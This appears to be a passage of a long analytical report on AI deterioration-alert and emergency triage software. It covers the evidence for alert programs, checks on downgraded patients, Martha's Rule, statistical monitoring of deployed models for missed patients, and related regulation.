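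Of the patients with live alerts, 15.8% died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, severity of illness, existing trends and other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (plausible range 10% to 22%). They estimate that the program prevented 3 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients, or 520 a year, but applying that rate to the 153,000 eligible hospital stays they counted per year gives about 460.

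An effect of that size is surprising because the researchers could not find its cause. Vital-sign measurements, treatments and decisions about resuscitation were much the same in both groups. The researchers did not randomize patients, and only the first three hospitals started in a random order. They acknowledge that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could explain the result.

If care had improved generally, the death rate should also have fallen among patients who never triggered an alert. It fell by only 3%, which could be due to chance, so the comparison supports the view that the program reduced deaths. However, these patients' intensive care admissions fell by 6%, so something else may have changed at the same time.

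Evidence from other hospitals is mixed. Escobar and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which alerts to a rapid response team shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths. They also cite an automated version of NEWS that did not change deaths or intensive care admissions. Ward nurses largely ignored it. The remote team and the protected rapid response nurse may therefore matter more than the accuracy of the score.

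*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a stronger design to test a response program built around Epic's general deterioration score. The study compared patients who scored just above the alert cut-off with those just below it. These patients are almost equally ill, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the cut-off probably comes from the response to the alert. The risk of an emergency escalation in care was about 10 percentage points lower just above the cut-off, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 points. The design measures the benefit only for patients near the cut-off, and those with much lower scores got no alert.

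### TREWS and the speed of the response

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, relies on the patient's own clinicians for the second check. When it flags a patient, a clinician opens a page in the record and enters whether their evaluation confirms sepsis.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports how quickly clinicians at five hospitals evaluated alerts from a sepsis warning system. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, another 20% within three hours and 16% later, and never evaluated the other 11%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

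This is a much better response than many alerts get. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. It attributes much of the difference to the involvement of nurses and intensive care doctors in designing TREWS. TREWS also demanded less of staff at one hospital, where it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting clinicians because they had asked for fewer early warnings. Waiting probably reduced false alarms, but it also lost some of the time an earlier alert could have saved.

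In a study by Adams and colleagues, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* (2025), reports that antibiotics started 1.85 hours sooner.

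Patients in both groups had alerts, so the 3.3-point difference does not measure the effect of installing TREWS. Clinicians may respond faster when sepsis is obvious than when the patient has several illnesses that could explain the same signs. A short-staffed ward may also confirm alerts late and give worse care in other ways. Adjusting for severity of illness only partly corrects for these differences.

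*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), which pooled 18 studies of various systems, is a better guide to the effect of having alerts. The risk of death was 19% lower with alerts than without. However, many hospitals introduce an alert together with training and new treatment protocols, so the software may account for only part of the difference.

Neither TREWS nor Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor prompts a second check on a patient it has failed to flag. TREWS identified 82% of sepsis cases, and the Advance Alert Monitor identified only 49% of patients who deteriorated. In the Kaiser evaluation, about half of the patients who died in hospital had never reached the alert threshold. Staff expected some of those deaths, but the remote nurses could not have helped the other patients, however quickly they responded to alerts.

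### A second look at levels 4 and 5

A hospital has to look for missed patients among those it has rated as safe. *Beyond Vital Signs* presents a model for this purpose, built using the 10,792 Korean patients at levels 4 and 5. The model predicts which of them will later move to level 1, 2 or 3. Its inputs include vital signs, pain, the main complaint, how the patient arrived and how long ago the symptoms began.

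The model's AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for NEWS. Most triage models have a higher AUROC, but this task is harder because nurses had already removed the patients who looked ill, and most of those left had fairly normal vital signs. The researchers tested three cut-offs on 2,165 patients whose records they had not used to build the model.

| Predicted risk that triggers a second look | Undertriaged patients found | Low-level patients flagged | Patients checked for each one found |
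|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 86% | 10.4 |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | 7.7 |
| 10% | 57% | 25% | 5.1 |

A nurse who picked patients at random would have to check an average of 11.5 to find one, so the lowest cut-off is hardly better than chance. At the researchers' preferred cut-off of 5%, the nurse would have to check about a third fewer patients than by picking at random.

Flagging half of all low-level patients would be practical at the two hospitals, which together saw only about 30 such patients a day. A nurse would check 16 of them and find two who needed a higher level. At five minutes each, the checks would take 80 minutes. The three Yale departments that use TriageGO had about 180 low-acuity visits a day, so checking the same share there would take eight hours.

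The larger doubt is whether the model can find patients whom staff would miss. In its training data, a patient counted as undertriaged only if a clinician later raised the level. If nobody noticed that a patient was seriously ill, the model learned that the low level was correct. It may therefore be best at finding the patients whom staff would have found anyway. It could still help staff find them sooner, but a count of corrected levels can't show how many additional dangerous cases it would find.

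The researchers also replaced missing measurements with normal values. They entered an oxygen saturation of 98% for the 80% of patients who had no reading, and a pain score of 0 for the 31% who had no score, although pain was the model's most important input. Other ways of filling the gaps gave similar AUROCs, from 0.72 to 0.75, which suggests that the choice matters little on average. But a patient who is too confused to describe pain could still get a falsely low score.

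No hospital was using the model when the study appeared, and the researchers say that others should test it on their own patients before using it. A useful trial would have nurses recheck every patient the model flags and a random sample of the rest, then compare how often they find something that changes the patient's care in the two groups.

### Martha's Rule

Patients and their families can notice a change that does not appear in any score. Martha Mills, a 13-year-old in England, died of sepsis in 2021 after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Her parents had repeatedly told hospital staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

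English hospitals began to introduce Martha's Rule in 2024. It allows patients, relatives and staff to call for an urgent review by a different team if they feel that nobody is responding to a patient's worsening condition. It also requires staff to ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

*Martha's Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that hospitals received 19,177 Martha's Rule calls up to July 2026, of which 5,660 concerned an acute deterioration. Of those 5,660 calls, 749 led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care and 2,683 to another change in treatment. So about 18% of all calls led to a change in the care of a deteriorating patient. Many of the others raised different problems, such as poor communication or a delayed test.

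NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) contains the most relevant figures for missed alerts. Between June 2025 and March 2026, hospitals had recorded an early-warning score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration.

| | Score too low to trigger a review | Score high enough to trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,816 | 439 |
| Transfer to a higher level of care or a specialist | 254 | 90 |
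| Other change in treatment | 994 | 270 |
| Advice only | 568 | 79 |

In the first column, 1,248 calls changed the care of patients whose scores were too low to bring anyone to the bedside. The second column shows a different failure, in which the score was high enough for a review but somebody still had to call.

The 81% figure (1,816 of 2,255) is not the share of deteriorating patients that early-warning scores miss, because patients with low scores are bound to be overrepresented among the calls. People call when they think staff are not responding, and staff usually do respond to a high score. Nurses would also have found some of these patients at the next round of observations, but without a comparison group the data cannot show how many. NHS England warns against using the data to compare ways of detecting deterioration.

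The reviews take little staff time because calls are rare. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six each. The low number of calls is also the scheme's main limitation. Patients who have no visitors or speak little English are less likely to call, and triage may already serve these same patients badly. An interim evaluation at three hospitals found that people felt the scheme gave them a stronger voice, but that hospitals needed to make it better known and easier to use for those who struggle to speak up.

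The daily question may help such patients. It prompted 448 of the deterioration calls with a recorded reason. Of those 448 calls, 80% led to a transfer or a change in treatment, compared with 71% of calls with another cause.

People in emergency waiting rooms will get the same right by March 2028. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) describes a pilot in seven hospital trusts, which received 69 calls in about seven months. Some led to urgent surgery or intensive care, and the trusts needed no extra clinical staff. The low number of calls shows that the scheme is workable, but not how many undertriaged patients it finds. The national research institute will fund a fuller evaluation of outcomes and staffing, according to NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026).

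### A tool that may raise a level but never lower it

All of these checks happen after a patient has been given a low urgency level. A hospital could instead make low levels harder to assign. The strictest proposal would let software raise a patient's urgency but never lower it.

Korea already lets triage staff change a patient's level during a visit only to a more urgent one, and ESI guidance also tells nurses not to assign a less urgent level later. The same rule works for software only if nurses enter a level, which takes a few seconds, before they see the recommendation. Otherwise the tool can still lower levels without the record showing it.

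Checking patients twice mainly takes up beds and the time of staff who treat urgent patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are critically ill. A nurse alone rates 33 of them as urgent, along with 190 other patients. A tool alone rates 40 of them as urgent, along with 150 others. If their mistakes are unrelated and the department always uses the more urgent rating, together they find about 47 of the critically ill patients but also rate 310 others as urgent. Compared with the nurse alone, that is 14 more critically ill patients found and 120 more patients rated urgent unnecessarily. In practice, nurses and tools tend to miss the same patients, so the gain would be smaller.

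The rule would also remove most of the benefit hospitals want from a program like TriageGO, since many of the patients it moved to level 4 or 5 at Yale belonged there. A narrower rule could forbid only moves out of levels 1 and 2. Roughly four-fifths of the shift at Yale could have gone ahead under that rule, because most of it came from level 3. But a young patient with chest pain and a torn aorta could still go from level 3 to the fast-track area.

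Korea's experience shows that a whole country can use a rule that lets staff raise a patient's urgency but not lower it. It does not show how much harm the rule prevents, or how the rule would work with software. A hospital could estimate both before adopting the rule by following the patients whom the tool rates as less urgent than the nurse does.

### No downgrade without fresh vital signs

A second proposal is to block any downgrade unless the patient has a complete and recent set of vital signs. This would have stopped the software from turning a NEWS2 score of 9 into a 3 by using that morning's readings. The hospital has to define "complete" and "recent", for example as all six NEWS2 measurements within the past 30 minutes. The software also needs the time of each measurement.

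Taking vital signs adds little time at the triage desk, where the nurse is already with the patient. Many of the Korean patients lacked only an oxygen reading, which takes less than a minute with a finger probe. Taking vital signs later requires more time because somebody has to find the patient in the waiting room. If each of the 58 extra low-acuity patients a day at Yale had needed a full new set of vital signs, at four minutes each, the three departments would have spent a total of about four hours a day taking them.

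When the system blocks a change to a lower urgency level, leaving the level blank on the screen could mislead staff, as withheld predictions apparently did in the Michigan experiment. It would be safer for the screen to keep the more urgent level and name the missing measurement, so that the nurse knows what to measure.

Rechecking vital signs does not help a patient whose readings look normal despite a serious problem, such as one who is bleeding but takes a beta-blocker, which can keep the heart rate from rising.

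### A second person for each downgrade

The third proposal would require a second nurse or a doctor to confirm every downgrade. At two minutes each, 58 confirmations a day would take about two hours across Yale's three departments. The interruptions may be a bigger problem than the time, because the second person has to stop other work. On a crowded night, the patient may have to wait for the confirmation as well as for treatment.

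Kaiser's remote nurses provide the closest working example of such a review. However, they review alerts about patients the software rates as in danger, so their results may not apply to patients it rates as safe.

Confirming downgrades is dull, and most downgrades will be correct. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, a department with 19 downgrades a day will have a dangerous one about every five days. A reviewer who has approved 99 in a row may approve the next without much thought, especially when the software and a colleague have already agreed on it.

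Hiding the proposed level would make the second opinion more independent. The reviewer would see the patient or the record, choose a level, and only then learn what the tool had recommended. This takes longer than clicking "confirm", so a hospital might reserve it for downgrades from level 2 and for patients with chest pain, a head injury or another complaint that can hide a dangerous illness. To test whether reviewers are paying attention, the hospital could occasionally add made-up patients with unsafe downgrades to their lists and count how many of those downgrades they reject.

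## Monitoring the software for missed patients

A second check can correct one patient's urgency level, but to learn that a program rates many patients too low, a hospital has to track some count across thousands of visits and notice when it changes. Some counts are available the same day but are only loosely related to harm, while others measure harm directly but take months.

### From same-day signals to death reviews

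The table lists seven signals, from roughly the fastest to the slowest. The delays are estimates.

| Signal | Delay | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of inputs | Hours | A broken data feed | Values that are present but old or wrong |
| Share of patients at each level | Days | A sudden shift toward lower levels | Errors that cancel out in the totals |
| Override rate | Weeks | Advice that nurses find implausible | Wrong advice that nurses accept |
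| Trigger events | Weeks | Serious illness after a low level | Patients who go to another hospital |
| Random chart audits | Months | Errors that did no visible harm | Rare errors |
| Incident reports | Months | How a particular failure happened | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Death reviews | Months | The worst outcomes | Survivors with lasting damage |

Suppose a group of departments sees 500 patients a day, about as many as the three at Yale that use TriageGO. If the software normally lacks an oxygen saturation reading for 5% of them, that is 25 patients a day, give or take about 5. If a faulty interface raises the share to 20%, the count rises to 100, and an analyst can see the problem by evening. Feng, Phillips and colleagues point out in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) that hospitals can chart a model's inputs even when its outcomes are hard to measure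 or arrive late.

The drawback of using many charts is frequent false alarms. Analysts often set the alarm limit at three standard deviations from the average, known as a three-sigma limit, which gives each daily chart a false alarm about once a year. A hospital that charts 40 inputs would get one about every nine days.

The meaning of an input can also change while the data remain complete and accurate. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle. The older test was rarely positive except after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive versions are positive in many other conditions. A chart of missing values would not reveal this change, so the hospital should also chart the share of positive results. Finlayson and colleagues advise the IT department to flag in advance every hospital-wide change that affects a model's data.

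The share of patients at each urgency level is almost as quick to measure. If a hospital has 500 visits a day and 35% are at level 4 or 5, the weekly share is typically within one percentage point of that, so a rise to 38% would stand out within a week. The rise may be harmless, because patients are less sick in some seasons. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest predicting the seasonal pattern and charting the difference from it. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If a software update moves 20 sick patients a day from level 3 to level 4 and 20 healthier ones from level 4 to level 3, the share stays the same.

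Override rates are most useful when the hospital counts the times nurses raise a patient's urgency separately from the times they lower it. Suppose nurses normally raise the urgency of 8% of the patients the program puts in level 4. If that rate rises to 12%, the program may be getting worse. If it falls to 4%, the program may have improved, or nurses may have stopped checking its advice. Someone has to read a sample of the charts to find out which.

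A trigger event is an outcome that prompts staff to review the original decision. For triage software, a hospital might use a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of the patient being assigned a low urgency level, a return visit within three days that ends in admission, or a death within a week. On the wards, it might review every emergency transfer that happened without an earlier alert. Many trigger events are not caused by a triage mistake, since a patient with a sprained ankle can have an unrelated heart attack the next day.

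Reviewers who know that a patient died may think the danger was obvious from the start. Hospitals can reduce this bias by mixing in patients who did well and hiding the outcome until the reviewer has chosen an urgency level. Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe a similar precaution in a project to update a delirium model, where the people who judged whether patients were delirious could not see the model's predictions. Reviewers eventually need the program's recommendation, the data behind it and the software version, so the hospital has to save all three at the time of triage.

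Random chart audits can reveal errors that led to no recorded outcome, which trigger events can't. But if one in every 1,000 patients the program rates low is critically ill, an audit of 100 random charts a month will find one such patient every ten months on average. Finding no misses in 300 charts would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%, ten times the rate in this example. Auditors find more misses if they concentrate on patients whom the program rated lower than the nurse did. If those patients make up a tenth of the low-acuity group and account for half of its misses, auditing 100 of their charts a month will find a miss every two months on average.

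Incident reports are a poor way to measure how often a tool fails, since staff can report only what they notice. A rise in reports may also mean that staff have become more willing to report. The reports are useful because they can describe problems that totals would not show. For example, a nurse may write that the program always suggests level 4 for patients who arrive with a translator. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a formal process for such reports to trigger a review by a committee that oversees the hospital's AI.

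Death reviews come last and cover the fewest patients. Reviewers can connect a death with the software only if they look up what it recommended, perhaps two weeks earlier and before the patient moved through several departments.

### A control chart for missed patients

A control chart plots a count over time with a limit that the count should rarely exceed by chance. The following example uses assumed figures. A group of departments has 5,400 low-acuity visits a month, about as many as the three Yale departments, and 1 in 1,000 of these patients is critically ill and missed. The expected number of misses is therefore 5.4 a month. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number *m*, so the three-sigma limit is:

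limit = *m* + 3√*m* = 5.4 + 3 × 2.32 = 12.4

An alarm goes off in any month with 13 or more misses. The second column of figures is for a hospital with a third as many patients.

| | 5,400 visits a month | 1,800 visits a month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses a month | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Three-sigma limit | 12.4 | 5.8 |
| Chance of an alarm each month if the miss rate doubles | 29% | 16% |
| Average wait for that alarm | 3.5 months | 6.4 months |
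| False alarms if nothing has changed | One in 22 years | One in 8 years |

After a software fault doubles the miss rate, the larger group gets an alarm in about three months out of ten. By the first alarm, the fault will have added about 19 missed patients on average. The smaller hospital gets an alarm in about one month in six and has more false alarms.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is somewhat faster because it combines each month's result with those of earlier months. The analyst subtracts 8, which is about halfway between the normal and the doubled count, from each month's misses and adds the result to a running total that never drops below zero. If the alarm limit is 6, counts of 11, 10 and 12 take the total from zero to 3, 5 and then 9, which sets off an alarm in the third month. The same counts would not set off an alarm on the ordinary chart. In the larger group, CUSUM cuts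 the average wait for an alarm from 3.5 months to 2.8 without causing more false alarms.

The figures for both charts hold only if the hospital finds every missed patient. If it finds only half, the expected count falls to 2.7 and the limit to 7.6. A doubled miss rate then sets off the ordinary chart in 18% of months instead of 29%.

A hospital could lower the limit to get earlier warnings, but this would cause more false alarms. It could also pool its counts with other hospitals that run the same software. Pooling works well for detecting a fault in the program itself, but data from the other hospitals can hide a fault at one site, such as a broken interface.

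### Outcomes that arrive late or go unrecorded

A hospital that counts deaths within 30 days can't complete its count for January until early March. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest also tracking an earlier outcome, such as survival after 5 days for a model that predicts survival after 30. The early outcome can be an imperfect substitute, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. For triage, a hospital could track how many patients enter intensive care within a day of being given a low urgency level. This measure would miss slower illnesses, such as an infection that becomes dangerous on the fourth day.

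Assigning a patient a low urgency level reduces what the hospital learns about them, because staff order fewer tests for patients who seem to have minor problems. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients with headaches have a dangerous cause. At level 3, tests find 9 of them. At level 4, staff order fewer scans and find 5. If a new program moves all 1,000 patients to level 4, the recorded rate of dangerous illness falls from 0.9% to 0.5%, and the program seems to be choosing safer patients even though 10 of them still have a dangerous cause.

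More records of the same kind would repeat the error, so the hospital has to collect information that doesn't depend on the triage level. For example, it can telephone a random sample of low-acuity patients a week later. These calls can establish whether a patient got worse or saw another doctor, although they can't diagnose an illness.

Some missed patients go to a different hospital when they get worse, perhaps because they have lost confidence in the first. If 3 in 10 returning patients do this, the first hospital records only 7 in 10 return visits. A chart can still detect a change if that share stays constant, but the smaller counts make detection slower. If a new emergency department opens nearby and more patients go there, recorded return visits will fall and triage will appear to have improved. Regional records and death registries can identify some of the patients missing from the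 hospital's records, usually after a delay.

Changes in billing can have an even larger effect. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals recorded 2.8 times as many cases of severe sepsis almost immediately after new US sepsis codes and payment categories took effect. Recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell at the same time, probably because hospitals were now counting milder cases. A monitoring program that relied on billing codes would have shown a sudden change in its sepsis model's accuracy even if the model and the patients had stayed the same.

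### When treatment makes a correct alert look wrong

Treatment prompted by an alert can distort monitoring as well as retraining. If the treatment works, the patient stays well and the alert looks like a false alarm. Statisticians call such treatment a confounding medical intervention.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without the tool. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations.

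| | If alerts changed nothing | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 20 of 800 (2.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The tool appears less accurate as treatment becomes more effective, so the hospital might retrain it or switch it off even though its true accuracy hasn't changed. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low.

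The rate among unflagged patients, which a hospital most needs when looking for missed patients, is the same in both columns. It stays unbiased only if the tool affects care solely through its alerts. Automation bias breaks this assumption. If nurses check a patient less often because no alert has appeared, more unflagged patients will deteriorate. The rising rate would still be a reason to investigate, but the hospital couldn't tell whether the software had become less accurate or the staff more complacent. The assumption also fails for a program like TriageGO, which gives every patient an urgency level and so can change anyone's care.

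Ansari and colleagues derive a correction for sensitivity. Let *A* be the share of patients flagged, *m* the share of unflagged patients who deteriorate, and *D*₀ the share of all patients who would have deteriorated without the tool:

sensitivity = 1 − *m*(1 − *A*) / *D*₀

In the example, this gives 1 − (0.025 × 0.8) / 0.1, or 80%. The hospital knows *A* and *m* but can't observe *D*₀. It has to estimate *D*₀ by adding the deteriorations that the extra treatment prevented to those in its records. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points on average, and the share of patients treated rose from 10% to 30% when the hospital introduced the tool. The extra treatment then prevented 4 deteriorations per 100 patients. Adding these to the 6 per 100 in the records gives a *D*₀ of 10%.

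The correction recovered the true values in simulations, where the researchers knew those values. A real hospital must first estimate how well the treatment works from records of ordinary care, in which sicker patients tend to get more treatment. No test can confirm that the analysts have adjusted for every such difference. The method also applies only to tools that make one prediction per patient, not to a score that changes every 15 minutes.

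Another approach is to track only the untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. A plain AUROC among untreated patients would be misleading, because the model rates most of them as low-risk. The researchers instead compare patients with the same predicted risk.

Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 10% risk. Clinicians treat the ones who look worst, so only 7% of the untreated patients deteriorate. The 3-point gap is a bias, but if it stays constant, a later rise from 7% to 12% still shows that the group's risk has gone up by 5 points. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues prove that a standard monitoring method remains valid when the bias is constant. The method is also valid if treatment depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts.

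The gap may not stay constant, because clinicians' trust in a tool changes as they use it. In the simulations, over-trust could also delay detection, because few untreated patients remain at high scores when staff treat almost everyone who has one. This is less of a problem for missed patients, who by definition have low scores and mostly go untreated.

The researchers tested a CUSUM version of the method on past records for a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The calculator with fixed weights set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they kept retraining remained accurate. They warn that a hospital must not use the same patients for both retraining and monitoring, because the test would no longer be independent.

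According to Feng, Phillips and colleagues, the best method on statistical grounds alone is to hide the tool's output for a random selection of patients. Ansari and colleagues object that hiding a tool that has become part of normal care may put those patients at risk. This objection is weaker for a triage program that mostly lowers urgency, because nurses would triage those patients using their own judgment, as was standard before the program.

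The larger obstacle for such a program is the small number of patients. If a hospital hid the recommendation for 5% of 5,400 monthly low-acuity visits, it would have 270 comparison patients a month and, at 1 miss per 1,000, one missed patient about every four months. That sample is large enough to measure how far the software shifts triage levels, but far too small to compare serious misses. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) makes the general point that what a hospital chooses to monitor determines whether it can rely on ordinary records or needs an experiment.

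### Shadow mode before launch and after updates

A hospital can temporarily avoid the treatment problem by running the software in shadow mode, where staff don't see the scores and so can't act on them. Shadow mode also tests the software on live data, including late entries and missing readings that may not be apparent in old records.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently before using it in a new setting, because accuracy often drops there. They cite a program that predicted the course of rheumatoid arthritis. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 at the university hospital where researchers developed it to 0.74 at a public hospital. An AI system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study and less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals.

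The rarer the illness, the longer the test should last. Suppose 1 in 100 patients is critically ill. At 500 visits a day, a 40-day test would include 200 critically ill patients. If the software rates 160 of them as urgent, its measured sensitivity is 80%, and the true figure is probably between 74% and 85%. A department with 100 visits a day would need more than six months to reach the same precision.

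The most important charts to review are those of patients whom the software rated less urgent than the nurse did. In shadow mode, the hospital can identify all of these patients before the software influences any decision. But reviewers can't judge these cases by outcome alone. If the nurse assigned level 2 and the software assigned level 4, the patient received level 2 care and may have done well because of it. Reviewers should check whether the patient needed urgent treatment as well as whether the patient was harmed.

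Shadow mode is equally useful after an update. Feng, Phillips and colleagues warn that an update can make a model worse, and that an average improvement may not extend to every group of patients. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients while staff see only the old one's results. If the two disagree about 2% of 500 daily visits, staff would need to review ten charts a day, or fewer if they review only those where the new version chose a less urgent level. This would reveal when some patients move down a level and others move up, even if the total at each level stays the same.

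Testing in shadow mode cannot measure how staff will react to the program's advice. A program that is right about 95% of patients in shadow mode may still do harm if nurses accept its advice about the other 5%. The hospital therefore has to keep monitoring after launch, when outcomes are harder to interpret.

### How many hospitals test their models

Most US hospitals that use predictive models say they check them. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 national survey in which 71% of hospitals used such models. The percentages in the table are shares of those hospitals.

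| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The last column shows that almost one in five respondents couldn't say whether anyone monitored the models after launch. This is troubling because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. Only about 3% reported that nobody monitored the models.

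The true figures may be lower than these because only 51% of hospitals responded, and those with good monitoring may have been more likely to respond, even though the researchers weighted the results for differences in hospital size and type. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* says the survey asked about checks on the hospital's own data. But the published categories don't distinguish hospitals that count alerts once a year from those that look for missed patients every week.

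Reports on the 2023 survey gave much lower figures. Healthcare Dive wrote that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy locally and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues found that 80% had tested at least some models for accuracy and 73% for bias, while 63% and 44% had tested all or most of them. Healthcare Dive's figures therefore probably include only hospitals that tested most of their models. On that stricter measure, testing improved in 2024. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, cites another survey in which 47% of hospitals did not assess accuracy at all.

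Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risk were more likely to test them locally than those that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. That is reassuring for early-warning scores, but small and independent hospitals test less often. They also have too few patients for a sensitive control chart, so they would benefit most from pooled data.

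In 2024, 80% of the hospitals with predictive models got some of them from the company that supplies their electronic records. Such a company could combine data from hundreds of hospitals, but Feng, Phillips and colleagues note that it would have a conflict of interest in judging its own product. They expect hospitals and suppliers to share the work of maintaining models, and want an independent body to monitor them. They propose that a permanent team of clinicians, statisticians and IT staff do the hospital's share.

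There is little evidence that monitoring protects patients. Feng, Phillips and colleagues wrote in 2022 that very few studies had evaluated continuous monitoring of medical AI, and most of those used simulated data or records from a single private source. In their own simulation of a program that forecasts blood pressure, a control chart detected a change after only five patients. But every patient in that simulation had a measured blood pressure to compare with the forecast, whereas a chart of missed patients gets one useful event per 1,000 visits.

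The firing-rate charts in Oregon are better evidence from a working hospital, because they exposed four faults that nobody had noticed. However, the charts monitored fixed rules, and the study did not measure whether patients fared better afterwards. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* says that many health systems lack the staff and equipment to monitor models routinely.

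### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage software as high-risk, but its duties for such software do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tool that ranks emergency patients without any clinical assessment has the earlier deadline. A triage tool that counts as a medical device and needs an independent assessor's approval has the later one. A program that estimates the risk of critical illness would probably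 have the later deadline too, although it influences care more than a tool that makes no clinical assessment. Once the duties apply, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, and hospitals must monitor how the systems work in use.

In the United States, decision-support software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and now says it will not enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation. The review condition is hard to meet in triage, because a nurse has only a few minutes per patient and a company may keep its software's thresholds secret. *Strategies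 for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that both the FDA and European authorities stress continued monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that hospitals monitor AI tools after launch and report safety problems confidentially to outside organizations. Shared reports could help most with rare errors. A hospital that finds one unexplained miss may attribute it to chance, but if ten hospitals with the same program each report one in the same month, the program is more likely than chance to be the cause.
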